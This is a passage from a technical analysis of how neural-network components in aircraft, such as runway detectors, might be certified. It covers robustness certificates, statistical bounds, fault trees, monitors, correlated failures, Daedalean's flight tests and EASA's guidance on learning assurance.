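This majority vote is hard to overturn. Suppose that f gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies. An attacker who changes the picture by a distance d (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) shifts all the copies by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues prove that this can't push the label's share below

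Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The share stays above one half as long as d is smaller than the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

No change smaller than R, whether random or adversarial, can alter g's label. The theorem makes no assumption about f, so it applies to networks of any size.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the algorithm estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit for p at 99.9% confidence. If all 100,000 agree, this limit is

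0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993,

and the radius is about 3.8σ. With one dissenting copy the limit is still just above 0.9999, and with two it falls below.

The figure 0.99993 is an intermediate step in the calculation, though it looks like a reliability figure. The certificate is a guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that no change smaller than R alters the label of this one picture. Because the algorithm generates all the randomness itself, engineers can raise the confidence as far as they like with more computing. Going from 99.9% to 99.9999% takes twice as many copies. More computing cannot show whether the label is correct or how the network will behave on the next picture.

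Cohen and colleagues built several classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using different amounts of noise. The best one for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of the test photographs correctly, and for 49% it was both correct and certified at that radius. A change of size 0.5 could alter a single pixel by half the brightness range. For a radius of 3, the certified share fell to 12%. The 99.9% confidence applies to each picture separately, so up to ten of every 10,000 certificates could be expected to be false.

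Smoothing also adds computation in service. The guarantee covers g and not the original network f, so the aircraft would have to run f on many noisy copies of every camera image. With 100 copies, this took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph on the researchers' hardware, whereas a runway detector that receives 30 images a second has about 0.03 seconds for each. The program returned no answer for 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%.

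### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits the difference between a network's error on the data its developers have and its error on new data from the same source. The randomness is in which cases ended up in the developers' data. If the developers set aside 100,000 cases and use them only for testing, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.0039 at 95% confidence, about 39 times the 10⁻⁴ limit. The exact binomial rule is again much tighter. It gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for a detector that gets every case right, and would support the 10⁻⁴ limit even if the detector had missed four runways.

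Researchers on generalisation usually want something harder, a bound based on the training data. Training selects the network that fits these data well, so the margin has to hold for every network that training could have produced. For M possible networks, n training cases and a confidence level of 1 − α, a textbook version is

margin = √((ln M + ln(1/α)) / 2n).

The network in the gRoMA experiment has 797,788 weights. At 32 bits per weight, there are 2 to the power of about 25.5 million possible networks, and the margin for 100,000 training pictures is 9.4. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is true but useless. For an ACAS Xu network with 13,000 weights, the margin is still 1.2.

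More refined bounds use a measure of the trained network's complexity, such as the size of its weights, instead of the number of possible networks. In the PAC-Bayesian approach, the margin depends on how far training has moved a probability distribution over classifiers from the one chosen beforehand. *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022), a doctoral thesis written with Airbus, used this approach to bound the average error of a weighted vote of many classifiers under random perturbations of the input. Its experiments were on simple tasks such as telling a handwritten 1 from a 7.

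EASA's *MLEAP* project tested whether such bounds are useful in aviation. Its three use cases were transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, finding damage on aircraft in photographs, and ACAS Xu. MLEAP updated a grid classifying the known bounds from an earlier EASA project, CoDANN, then chose some of them for its experiments. Airbus Protect, Numalis and the French metrology laboratory LNE carried out the work, which EASA published in 2024. The conclusions are the contractors' and do not commit EASA.

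The contractors found that the bounds can be precise for networks of moderate size but are "inconclusive" for deep ones. The bounds also behaved differently across architectures, so a result for one network did not carry over to the next. Some measures based on the size of the weights gave better values to networks that did worse on new data. Since all the bounds rest on assumptions about data quality, the contractors recommend supplementing them with statistical tests, simulation and conformal prediction.

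Generalisation bounds therefore have few uses at 0.9999. The project's own use cases had much lower accuracy targets, at 95% for damage detection and a 10% word error rate for transcription. ACAS Xu, the use case with the fewest inputs, hardly needs a bound, because engineers can compare the network with its table at every grid point, as Christensen and colleagues do for their Safety Nets.

### Conformal prediction

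Conformal prediction produces prediction sets with a guaranteed coverage. For a runway detector, it determines how large a square around each predicted corner has to be. Developers run the finished network on n calibration cases that it has not seen before and record, for each case, how far the predicted corner is from the true one. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position

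k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

A square that extends this far in every direction contains the true corner of the next case with probability at least 1 − α. The proof needs no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution. It requires only that all orderings of the new case and the calibration cases are equally likely, so that the new error is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 errors.

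A coverage of 0.9999 requires at least 9,999 calibration cases, because with fewer the position k exceeds n. With exactly 9,999, the rule picks the largest error, so a single mislabelled picture could determine the size of the square for every future landing.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn. For any one set of 9,999 cases, there is a probability of up to 0.9999⁹⁹⁹⁹, or 37%, that the true coverage is below 0.9999. Developers who use the largest error need 46,050 cases to be 99% confident that their own square reaches 0.9999. The zero-failure rule gives the same number because it also applies to a sample in which no case lies outside the square.

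An example from Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues shows how much the largest error can matter. Their toolbox can shrink or enlarge a safe set until it fits the sample, and they apply it to a network whose random inputs are occasionally extreme. The safe set in this case is a circle. With the method that needs 12,510 inputs, the circle encloses all the sampled outputs and has a radius of about 16,200. With the method that needs 3.8 million inputs, the circle can leave out the most extreme 0.1% and has a radius of about 770. The second method's guarantee is slightly weaker, because it allows for an error of 0.001 in the estimated share, so the smaller circle may contain only 99.8% of outputs.

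Conformal coverage holds on average over all conditions, so coverage at night may be below that average. Developers can calibrate separately for each condition, but then each condition needs its own 9,999 cases. Calibrating for day and night at 20 airports would take about 400,000 approaches.

Pictures from the same flight are similar, which violates the requirement that their order not matter. Treating each flight as one case would avoid this problem, but Xwing's nine test flights could then support at most 90% coverage.

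### A pass-or-fail test for regulators

Levy and Perl propose using such certificates in regulation, in two stages. First, an authority publicly sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of input disturbances that the certificate must cover. They regard these as value judgements that engineers cannot derive from the system, and compare them to a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. In the second stage, RoMA and gRoMA are used to calculate an upper bound on the network's failure probability. The network passes if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit, and it must be retested after any material update or change in its domain.

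Under the proposal, developers can't adjust the limit after seeing their results, and an independent laboratory can repeat the test without access to the network's weights. A second test can also prove a certificate wrong, whereas a description of a development process is difficult to disprove. These advantages come from the two stages, not from RoMA, so an authority could keep the stages and require an exact binomial test on new pictures instead.

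Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with their emergency-braking network, which has to detect pedestrians. The developer samples correctly classified pictures of pedestrians, alters them to imitate glare, scratches or sensor noise, runs the tools and compares the result with the limit. Levy and Perl report no sample size, robustness score or pass-or-fail result for any network. They call the example a structured proof of concept and leave full empirical validation to future work. They also write that it validates the framework's statistical properties under realistic industrial conditions, but it can't do that without measurements.

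Like gRoMA, the example also tests only pictures that the network already classifies correctly. A network that misses one pedestrian in 20 on a clear day could therefore pass if it reliably recognises the other 19 through glare and scratches, even though missing a pedestrian is the failure that matters most for an emergency brake.

Levy and Perl list many objections to their own approach. RoMA and gRoMA are academic tools that industry has not adopted, and an authority might choose a range of disturbances that misses the real hazards. Random sampling can overlook a narrow region in which the network fails badly. The certificate does not cover inputs outside the stated range, and there is a small chance that the true failure rate exceeds the certified limit. They also warn that Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that developers may have to give up networks that are safe enough. At 99%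 confidence, certifying a limit of 10⁻⁴ would take about 230 million pictures, even if every one had a perfect robustness score.

They consider the dependence on normally distributed scores the most critical threat. If the scores fail the normality test, they suggest either checking every possible input, which is feasible only for small problems, or narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores look normal. The second remedy limits the certificate to disturbances that suit the statistical method. For example, glare that produces non-normal scores would fall outside the certified range, though drivers would meet it as often as before.

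Passing the normality test does not guarantee that the upper bound holds either. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for the chance that the sampled pictures are unusually easy, but it assumes each picture's robustness score is correct. If the fitted curves underestimate the tail in the same way for most pictures, the average will be too optimistic, and adding more pictures will not correct it.

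## From the network's error rate to the aircraft's failure rate

A certificate for a runway detector bounds how often the detector fails, whereas aviation's limits apply to failure conditions. A missed runway leads to a failure condition only if nothing else on board makes up for it. A network that fails on one approach in 10,000 can therefore be part of a system with a much stricter limit if other equipment or the crew catches almost all of its failures. The arithmetic is simple, but it is much harder to show that the other equipment doesn't fail on the same approaches as the network.

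### From a missed runway to a fault tree

Once engineers have listed the failure conditions in a functional hazard assessment, they draw a fault tree for each serious one. The condition is at the top, and the branches below it are the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events of which one is enough:

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A)

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

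If A and B are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), and the AND gate multiplies two small probabilities to give a much smaller one.

Consider an aircraft that lands itself using a camera and a network that misses the runway on 10⁻⁴ of approaches. A runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the pictures and the network's output during flight, makes the aircraft break off the approach if something looks wrong. The failure condition is that the aircraft keeps descending without valid guidance. For this to happen, the network has to miss the runway and the monitor has to overlook the miss. If the monitor catches 99% of misses, the probability is

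10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per approach.

Under the FAA's rule for failures that matter in only one phase of flight, this counts as 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, which is within the limit for a major condition but ten times too high for a hazardous one. Other causes enter the fault tree through an OR gate, so their probabilities add to the network's. If the computer fails unnoticed on 10⁻⁷ of approaches, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and cutting the network's contribution tenfold would lower it only to 2 × 10⁻⁷.

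### When the monitor fails for the same reason as the network

The 99% has to be the share of the network's actual misses that the monitor catches. Suppose that all the misses occur in fog, which also hides the details the monitor relies on, so that it catches only half of them. The probability is then

10⁻⁴ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁵,

which is 50 times as high as before and five times the limit for a major condition. Even a little fog does damage. If a share f of the misses occurs in fog and the monitor catches 99% of the others, the probability is

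10⁻⁴ × [0.5f + 0.01(1 − f)],

or 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ when only a tenth of the misses occur in fog.

Engineers can measure this catch rate only on misses, which are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 99% of misses, they need 299 misses, and the monitor must catch every one. Collecting these takes about three million approaches, about as many as the zero-failure rule requires to show directly that the whole system fails on no more than 10⁻⁶ of approaches. Engineers need fewer flights if they produce misses in a simulator, but this works only if simulated fog affects the monitor the same way real fog does.

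*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021) describes a real monitor of this kind. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues wrote it at Daedalean, a Zurich company that studied its landing system with the FAA. One network finds the runway in a 12-megapixel picture, six times a second. Another examines a small crop around the runway and estimates six parameters of its shape, such as the angle between its edges. Conventional software converts these into the aircraft's position, using the runway's width from a database. The monitor scores how much each crop differs from the training data and rejects the crop if the score is too high.

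At the chosen threshold, Balduzzi and colleagues report a recall of 96.4% and a precision of 98.6%. The recall rises when they loosen the threshold, so it appears to be the share of valid crops that the monitor accepts. On this reading, the monitor rejects 3.6% of valid crops, and 1.4% of the crops it accepts are invalid. A fault tree needs the share of invalid crops that the monitor catches, and calculating that requires the number of invalid crops in the test. The monitor can't help when the first network misses a runway, because there is no crop to examine.

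Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, doubt that a monitor can make up for a network whose reliability nobody has established. Their report comes from a joint EASA and Daedalean project that ended in 2021. They criticise an industry standard, ASTM F3269-17, in which a trusted monitor supervises a complex function and switches to a trusted fallback when necessary. Finding a safe fallback may be the hardest part. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but stopping on a runway may be dangerous. Recognising an unsafe situation can also require a monitor as complex as the network, and switching between the network and the fallback can cause new problems. Even a perfect monitor would guarantee only that it detects the network's failures, however frequent they are.

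Cima and colleagues conclude that the network, its tracking software and the monitor together need a high assurance level, and that a supervising system cannot reduce that level. Their objection applies less strongly to a landing than to functions without a simple safe state, because an aircraft can usually break off an approach until shortly before touchdown. But it then needs fuel and some other way to land, and a monitor that raises many false alarms would use up both.

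A pilot can also serve as the fallback. If the pilot notices 99% of the misses that the monitor overlooks, the 10⁻⁶ in the example falls to 10⁻⁸. In fog, the pilot may see no more than the camera does. If the pilot notices half of these misses in fog, the 5 × 10⁻⁵ falls only to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

The pilot also greatly affects the severity class. Balduzzi and colleagues class wrong guidance without a warning as major if a pilot receives it as advice, and as catastrophic if the aircraft lands itself. For a large aeroplane, the rules permit major failures 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. The major rating assumes daylight and good visibility, in which the crew can see that the guidance is wrong. For a system that warns of other aircraft, Cima and colleagues assume that pilots stay as alert as they would be without it, which is far from certain. EASA asks applicants to test whether users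 can oversee an AI system and to assess whether those users might lose the skills they need to take over.

### Successive pictures

An approach lasts minutes, so a single wrong picture seldom matters. Daedalean's tracker gives up a runway only after the network has missed it in several pictures in a row. If the network misses it in a share q of pictures, independently from one picture to the next, the chance of at least one run of n misses among N pictures is roughly

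N(1 − q)qⁿ.

Balduzzi and colleagues calculate how likely a tracker is to lose the runway when the network misses it in one picture out of ten. If the tracker stops after five misses in a row, the probability of losing the runway over five minutes, or 1,800 pictures, is about 1.6%. If it stops only after ten, the probability falls to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, but the tracker has to extrapolate the runway's position for longer, up to 1.7 seconds.

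A network with a 10% error rate seems to meet a target close to 10⁻⁷ only because the calculation treats successive pictures as independent. Balduzzi and colleagues call this a simplification. In their measurements, errors in the runway's shape stayed correlated for about three seconds on average, or roughly 18 pictures. On one approach to a runway in the validation set, errors in one parameter stayed correlated for six seconds.

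Missed runways may not follow exactly the same pattern, but suppose the misses come in runs of ten pictures on average, so that each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another. With the same overall miss rate of 10%, five minutes contain about 18 runs, and 39% of them last at least ten pictures. The tracker would lose the runway about seven times in five minutes, instead of once in millions of approaches.

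Filtering out noise in the estimated position involves the same assumption. Daedalean uses a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from the aircraft's previous motion. Balduzzi and colleagues simulated two landing approaches 20 times each, and the filter removed the large outliers. But they drew a new random error for every picture, so the errors were independent. Averaging the 12 pictures from two seconds of flight would reduce independent errors by a factor of about 3.5. If the errors stay correlated for three seconds and the correlation fades exponentially, the factor is only about 1.2. Averaging also doesn't reduce a constant bias. Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of the error statistics for the simulation because the network's errors there were clearly biased.

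Cima and colleagues explain why both patterns occur. Some errors come from isolated flaws in the network and disappear when the image changes slightly. Others occur because the situation is difficult or the training data contained too few similar examples, and these last as long as the situation does. Filtering removes mostly the first kind.

False detections behave similarly. Random ones rarely line up over several pictures, so the tracker discards them. During a test flight, however, Daedalean's system briefly tracked a river with two bridges because it looked like a runway in picture after picture. The 10⁻⁴ in the landing example therefore has to be the failure probability for a whole approach after filtering, and engineers can't calculate it by raising the error rate per picture to a power.

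### A second channel

Designers can also give the aircraft a second detector, so that it loses the runway only if both detectors miss it. If each has a failure probability p of 10⁻⁴ and they fail independently, the pair fails on 10⁻⁸ of approaches. Engineers often describe dependence by the share β of each channel's failures that have a common cause and affect both channels:

P(both fail) = βp + (1 − β)²p²

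With β = 0.1, the result is about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times worse than with independent channels. The term βp dominates unless β is tiny. To keep the result below 2 × 10⁻⁸, about twice the value for independent channels, the two channels may share no more than about one failure in 10,000.

Testing can hardly show that the pair has a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per approach. To support that rate at 95% confidence, engineers need 300 million approaches on which the pair never fails, the same number as for a single system with that target. They could instead collect one channel's misses and check how the other channel did on each. They would need about 30,000 misses, with the other channel finding the runway every time, and at one miss in 10,000 approaches, collecting that many would also take 300 million approaches. A claim of 10⁻⁸ therefore has to rest mainly on an argument that the channels are independent.

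With a second detector, the aircraft also needs a rule for when the two disagree. If only one reports a runway, the aircraft can accept it, which protects against misses but doubles the exposure to false runways. Or it can require both to agree and otherwise break off the approach. Misses alone would then cause it to break off about two approaches in 10,000.

### Evidence that separate development does not give independent failures

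John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independent failures on conventional software in 1986. Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million random inputs. Each version was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on some of these. If the failures had been independent, at least two versions would have failed on only about 126 inputs.

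A second version still helped. Two versions picked at random failed together on roughly 13 inputs in a million, about 50 times less often than the average single version failed. If their failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together about 1,900 times less often than a single version.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation the year before. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team writes a program that fails on input x. A single program fails with a probability equal to the average of θ over all inputs, written E[θ]. Two teams that never communicate produce programs that fail together with probability

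E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The variance, Var(θ), is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise, both teams tend to fail on the hard ones, and the pair does worse than it would if their failures were independent.

The formula applies to the runway detectors if θ(x) is the probability that a newly trained network misses the runway on approach x. Suppose that θ averages 10⁻⁴ over all approaches and that all misses occur on the 1% of approaches with fog, where each network fails with probability 10⁻². The pair then fails on 10⁻⁶ of all approaches, 100 times as often as independent networks would. If all misses instead occur on 0.1% of approaches, where each network fails with probability 0.1, the pair fails on 10⁻⁵ of all approaches, the same as with β = 0.1.

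Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This favours combining a camera with the radio beams of an instrument landing system, which fog hardly affects, rather than with another camera and network.

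Separately trained networks seem to share many of their errors. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measured how often image classifiers get the same pictures wrong, beyond the overlap expected from their error rates alone. Convolutional networks, a common type for images, made very consistent errors even when their designs differed greatly, but their overlap with human errors was only slightly above chance. These networks had error rates far above one in 10,000, so the results don't provide a value of β for a runway detector. But they make a value near zero implausible without specific evidence. They also suggest that a pilot is a more independent check than another network, at least when the pilot can see the runway.

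Daedalean's shape estimate comes from several networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. Disagreement among the networks is meant to indicate uncertainty, which works only if they make different mistakes. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a complete assessment would have to study and justify those differences.

### What developers have shown so far

Daedalean demonstrated its landing system in Florida on 31 March 2021, with FAA staff watching. A Cessna 182 flew 18 approaches on two flights, and the system gave useful guidance on most of them, including several towards an unfamiliar runway in severe glare. On two approaches with abrupt turns, it lost the runway for a few seconds because the onboard computer could run the detector only every 1.4 seconds. On two others, to a runway absent from the training data, a parallel runway made the system's uncertainty estimate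 so high that it gave no guidance, which is safer than guiding the aircraft to the wrong runway.

In a different error, which went unflagged, the system underestimated the aircraft's distance and altitude because the database contained a slightly wrong runway width. A second network using the same database would have made the same mistake. The monitor for unusual pictures was switched off because it was unfinished, but it could hardly have detected an error in the database.

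Even if one treats the 18 approaches as a random sample and counts only the two without guidance as failures, the upper limit on the failure probability is 31% at 95% confidence. Flight tests on this scale can reveal weaknesses, but they provide almost no evidence of whether a system meets a target of 10⁻⁴.

Balduzzi and colleagues drew fault trees for two problems from the flights, guidance that disappears without a warning and guidance that is wrong without a warning. The trees contain no probabilities, and the report does not give a failure rate for the complete system. The report's figure of 10⁻⁷ is the chance that a statistical bound on the average and spread of the shape network's errors is false. The bound assumes that the errors are normally distributed and the pictures are independent. It also assumes, "optimistically", that a test on a million pictures would have given the same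 results as the validation data. Collecting these pictures would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and 20 people would need about six weeks to label them.

The severity classes and assurance levels are more complete, and they depend mainly on what the aircraft does with a network's output. The table also includes the traffic-detection system that Cima and colleagues studied, and a hypothetical system for reading airport signs that Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel designed as a case study in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*.

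| System | Role | Worst failure condition | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway guidance | Advises the pilot | Major | D for finding the runway, C for guidance and monitoring |
| Runway guidance | Lands the aircraft | Catastrophic | D for finding the runway, A for guidance and monitoring |
| Traffic detection | Warns the pilot | Hazardous | Not published |
| Traffic detection | Avoids other aircraft by itself | Catastrophic | Not published |
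| Airport signs | Reads signs aloud to the pilot | Minor | D |
| Airport signs | Warns the pilot, then brakes | Major | C |
| Airport signs | Guides an autonomous aircraft on the ground | Hazardous or catastrophic | B or A |

Level D for finding the runway looks too low for an aircraft that lands itself. One possible cause in the fault tree for wrong guidance is that the system locks onto the wrong runway or something that isn't a runway. A pilot can reject such a choice, but an autonomous aircraft would need another way to check it.

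The severity of losing traffic detection depends on whether another aircraft is nearby. Cima and colleagues class an undetected loss on an autonomous aircraft as catastrophic when there is a threat. They class it as hazardous when there isn't, because the aircraft is then only one event away from a catastrophe. Daedalean treated the tracking analysis, fault trees and assurance levels as confidential and left them out of the public version, so outsiders can't check how the network's error rate enters the calculation.

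All three versions of the sign reader use the same network. It has to find at least 95% of signs, a figure that Dmitriev and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily. That allows it to miss one sign in 20, which may be acceptable when the system is only a convenience and the pilot can read the signs anyway. The system has half a second to respond, enough for five pictures at the required ten per second. If misses were independent, the probability of missing a sign in all five would be about 3 × 10⁻⁷, but a dirty or badly lit sign is likely to be just as hard to recognise in every picture.

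The network scored above 99% on its validation pictures. The data consisted of only 500 synthetic pictures, 150 of them for testing, and about 50 real frames from videos of taxiing aircraft. If the network made no mistakes on the synthetic test pictures, the upper limit on its error rate at 95% confidence would be 2%. If it made none on the real frames, the limit would be about 6%. Dmitriev and colleagues also added synthetic pictures until the network reached the desired precision on the test set, so the final score is not an independent result. They argue that their process satisfies the objectives for level D, which do not include a failure probability.

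In a later paper, *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev and colleagues raised the system to level C by adding a second, dissimilar network. This technique is established in conventional avionics, but its value for networks depends on how many errors the two share.

The work with Daedalean also informed regulation. The company's first joint study, published in 2020, was based on a landing system. EASA called it a major first step towards defining learning assurance, the agency's set of requirements for data, training and verification. In April 2021, EASA released draft guidance that drew on the joint projects. The FAA made the study by Balduzzi and colleagues public in May 2022, according to AVweb (2022), with a notice that it does not represent FAA policy.

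Engineers still have no agreed way to convert a network's errors into an hourly failure rate. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, proposes measuring how often a network's error exceeds a set threshold. It applies this exceedance rate to a system that helps helicopters align with a runway, but leaves converting the rate into a probability of failure per flight hour to future work.

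## How aviation regulators treat probability claims for neural networks

No aviation authority has settled how to convert a neural network's errors into an hourly failure rate, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has described how a company might do it. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, contains a method for estimating how likely a learned component is to fail, which EASA does not ask for with ordinary software. For now, EASA will not accept learned components at the two strictest assurance levels, however low the estimate.

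The concept paper isn't binding, and EASA warns that it does not by itself guarantee approval. But EASA can refer to it when setting the terms for a particular aircraft. In its May 2023 AI roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying earlier editions through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the existing rules do not fully cover.

### Estimating the probability of each failure mode

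EASA wants a learned component to bring no more risk than an equivalent conventional system. It keeps the usual safety assessment and adds steps for what it calls the AI/ML constituent, which is the trained model with its pre-processing and post-processing. The company applying for certification lists the ways the constituent can fail, such as missing a runway or reporting it in the wrong place, and chooses metrics that measure how often each failure occurs. When the safety assessment requires numbers, these metrics must provide "a conservative estimation" of the failure probabilities.

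One way to get such an estimate starts from the network's error on the data its developers have and adds a margin for new data:

out-of-sample error ≤ in-sample error + generalisation gap

The out-of-sample error is the average error on new inputs from the same source. EASA suggests defining the error so that it reflects the hazard. For a runway detector, the share of approaches on which the predicted corners are too far off for a safe landing is closer to the failure probability used in a fault tree. The average distance between the predicted and true corners would be a poor choice, because it can be small even if the network is badly wrong on a few approaches.

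EASA warns that such errors are averages, which can hide a much higher risk for an airline that flies mostly to one difficult airport. It also says in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analyses is "challenging" and needs further investigation.

### EASA's nine steps, with numbers

EASA illustrates the method in nine steps but gives no numbers. Suppose a company wants to put a neural-network runway detector on a large aeroplane, where failing to detect the runway is a major failure condition with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per approach. In tests on 100,000 independent approaches kept out of training, the detector missed the runway on two.

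1. The company describes the network's inputs and outputs, and the steps that conventional software carries out before and after it. Here, pictures go in, four corners come out, and conventional code calculates the aircraft's position.
2. It lists the failure modes. The remaining steps follow only one of them, the missed runway.
3. It chooses a metric and a provisional threshold. The metric is the share of approaches on which the network misses the runway, and the threshold is 10⁻⁴ because a monitor will catch most misses.
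4. It translates the metric into a probability. Two misses in 100,000 approaches give 2 × 10⁻⁵.
5. It calculates a generalisation bound and derives a margin from it. EASA accepts a bound based either on the model's complexity or on separate evaluation data. With the evaluation data, the exact binomial rule gives an upper limit of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence, so the margin is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵.
6. It adds the margin to the estimate. The result, 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, is about six times the limit.
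7. It analyses how the post-processing changes this probability. If the monitor catches nine misses out of ten and the aircraft then breaks off the approach, 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ remains, which is within the limit.
8. It looks for conditions in which errors are unusually frequent. If both misses happened with low sun on a wet runway, the company could add a sensor or switch the detector off in those conditions.
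9. It derives safety requirements, for example that the monitor must catch at least 90% of misses.

The choice in step 5 matters because complexity-based bounds are typically too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues point out that EASA acknowledges this. If the margin is too large, EASA suggests constraining the training so that a tighter bound applies, or changing the system's design.

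EASA also leaves open how conservative the estimate has to be, because its text on safety assessment sets no confidence level. With the same two misses, the upper limit is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ at 99.99%. In this example, a company would meet the 10⁻⁵ limit after step 7 if it chose 95% confidence, but not if it chose 99.99%.

The monitor is the weakest point. To show at 95% confidence that it catches at least nine out of ten misses, it would have to catch 29 misses out of 29, and the test produced only two. At the observed rate, 29 misses would take about 1.5 million approaches. Testing the network and monitor together would be quicker, because it would require only 300,000 approaches without a failure.

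For systems with duplicated functions, EASA tells companies to make sure the duplication brings the expected improvement, for example by checking that the errors are uncorrelated. It does not say how much correlation is acceptable.

### What the estimate leaves to the development process

EASA distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as camera noise or inconsistent labels, and some of it remains no matter how many pictures the developers add. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. For example, if the training pictures contain no snow-covered runways, nobody knows how the network will treat one, and adding pictures of them would reduce the uncertainty.

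Companies have to account for aleatory uncertainty in any numerical assessment. EASA deals with epistemic uncertainty through the process requirements of learning assurance, so the calculated failure probability is reliable only if that process worked. If nobody noticed that the training and test pictures contained no snow, the nine steps would still give 6.3 × 10⁻⁶, but that figure would be wrong for any airport where it snows.

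Learning assurance is meant to find such gaps, but finding them is demanding. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA requires evidence that the operational design domain contains no safety gaps. One method it suggests is to divide the domain into small cells and check how much data each contains. Dividing six conditions, such as distance, visibility and the height of the sun, into ten intervals each gives a million cells. Xwing's 23,442 real training pictures could cover at most 2.3% of them.

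A company must also plan for inputs outside the domain. The error rate applies only to inputs from inside the domain, so adding a margin to the rate does not cover these cases. EASA expects a monitor to detect them and other functions or procedures to keep the aircraft safe. It notes that checking the boundaries can be fairly simple for a few sensor values but much more complicated for images.

### The limit on assurance levels

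EASA will initially accept only AI/ML constituents that contain no items at level A or B, whatever probability a company calculates. It sets similar limits for air traffic software. EASA says this is because there is little experience with its guidance and it has no accepted means of compliance yet for some of the difficult objectives at the highest levels. It intends to revisit the limit once it has more experience.

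This leaves levels C and D for functions that matter to safety. The version of Daedalean's landing system that advises a pilot would qualify, but the version that lands the aircraft by itself needs level A for its guidance, which apparently includes one of the system's networks. The limit also excludes an airport sign reader that steers an autonomous aircraft on the ground, but not one that reads signs aloud.

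EASA also forbids companies to reduce the level of items within an AI/ML constituent. Industry guidelines for aircraft systems normally allow this when items are independent. For example, two independent level C items can together perform a function that would otherwise need level B. Without the prohibition, a company could try to get around the limit by pairing two networks. The prohibition may affect the sign reader that Dmitriev and colleagues raised to level C by adding a second network, if each network meets only level D and both belong to the same constituent.

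A system may contain several AI/ML constituents at different levels. EASA's wording also seems to allow a network at level C in a system with more serious failure conditions, if independent conventional equipment protects against the network's errors. A numerical estimate would be most useful in that case, because existing guidance for large aeroplanes expects detailed numerical analysis mainly for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. A largely qualitative assessment can be enough for major ones.

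The limit roughly matches what testing can show, though EASA does not justify it that way. At 95% confidence, about 300,000 approaches without a miss would support the level C limit of 10⁻⁵. The level B limit of 10⁻⁷ would take about 30 million, and few companies could fly or realistically simulate that many.

### Checking the estimate in service

European rules already require the holder of a design approval to collect and investigate failure reports and to tell the authority about potentially unsafe conditions. EASA can then order corrective action through an airworthiness directive. For learned components, EASA adds two objectives that a company must meet before the system enters service.

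The company must decide which data the aircraft will record so that it can detect declining performance and check whether the design assumptions still hold, for instance whether the weather and airports in service resemble those in the operational design domain. It must also set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. For aircraft, EASA suggests handling this monitoring like candidate certification maintenance requirements, which are recurring checks that a manufacturer proposes to find hidden failures in time. The company can then repeat its original safety analysis with data from service.

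Suppose 100 aircraft each fly four approaches a day with a detector that misses one runway in 10,000. The fleet would average between three and four misses a quarter. If the company set its threshold at eight misses a quarter, about 3% of quarters would reach it by chance. If the miss rate doubled, about 45% of quarters would reach it, so the company would probably notice within a year. This works only if the company also counts the misses that caused the pilots no trouble.

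At a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, the same fleet would average one miss every 68 years. Confirming such a low rate by counting failures would take too long to be useful. The company would instead have to monitor the inputs for changes. Those changes can show that an assumption no longer holds, but not how much the failure rate has risen.

### What the drafts of 2025 and 2026 change

EASA is now turning the concept paper into regulation. Its *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* names the paper's Issue 02 as the basis for the work and lists 17 sets of rules that may change, from airworthiness and pilot licensing to ground handling. The EU's AI Act prompted the task, because Article 108 of the Act requires EASA's rules to take account of its requirements for high-risk systems.

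Two of the drafts that followed are EASA's own, and industry committees are writing a third document.

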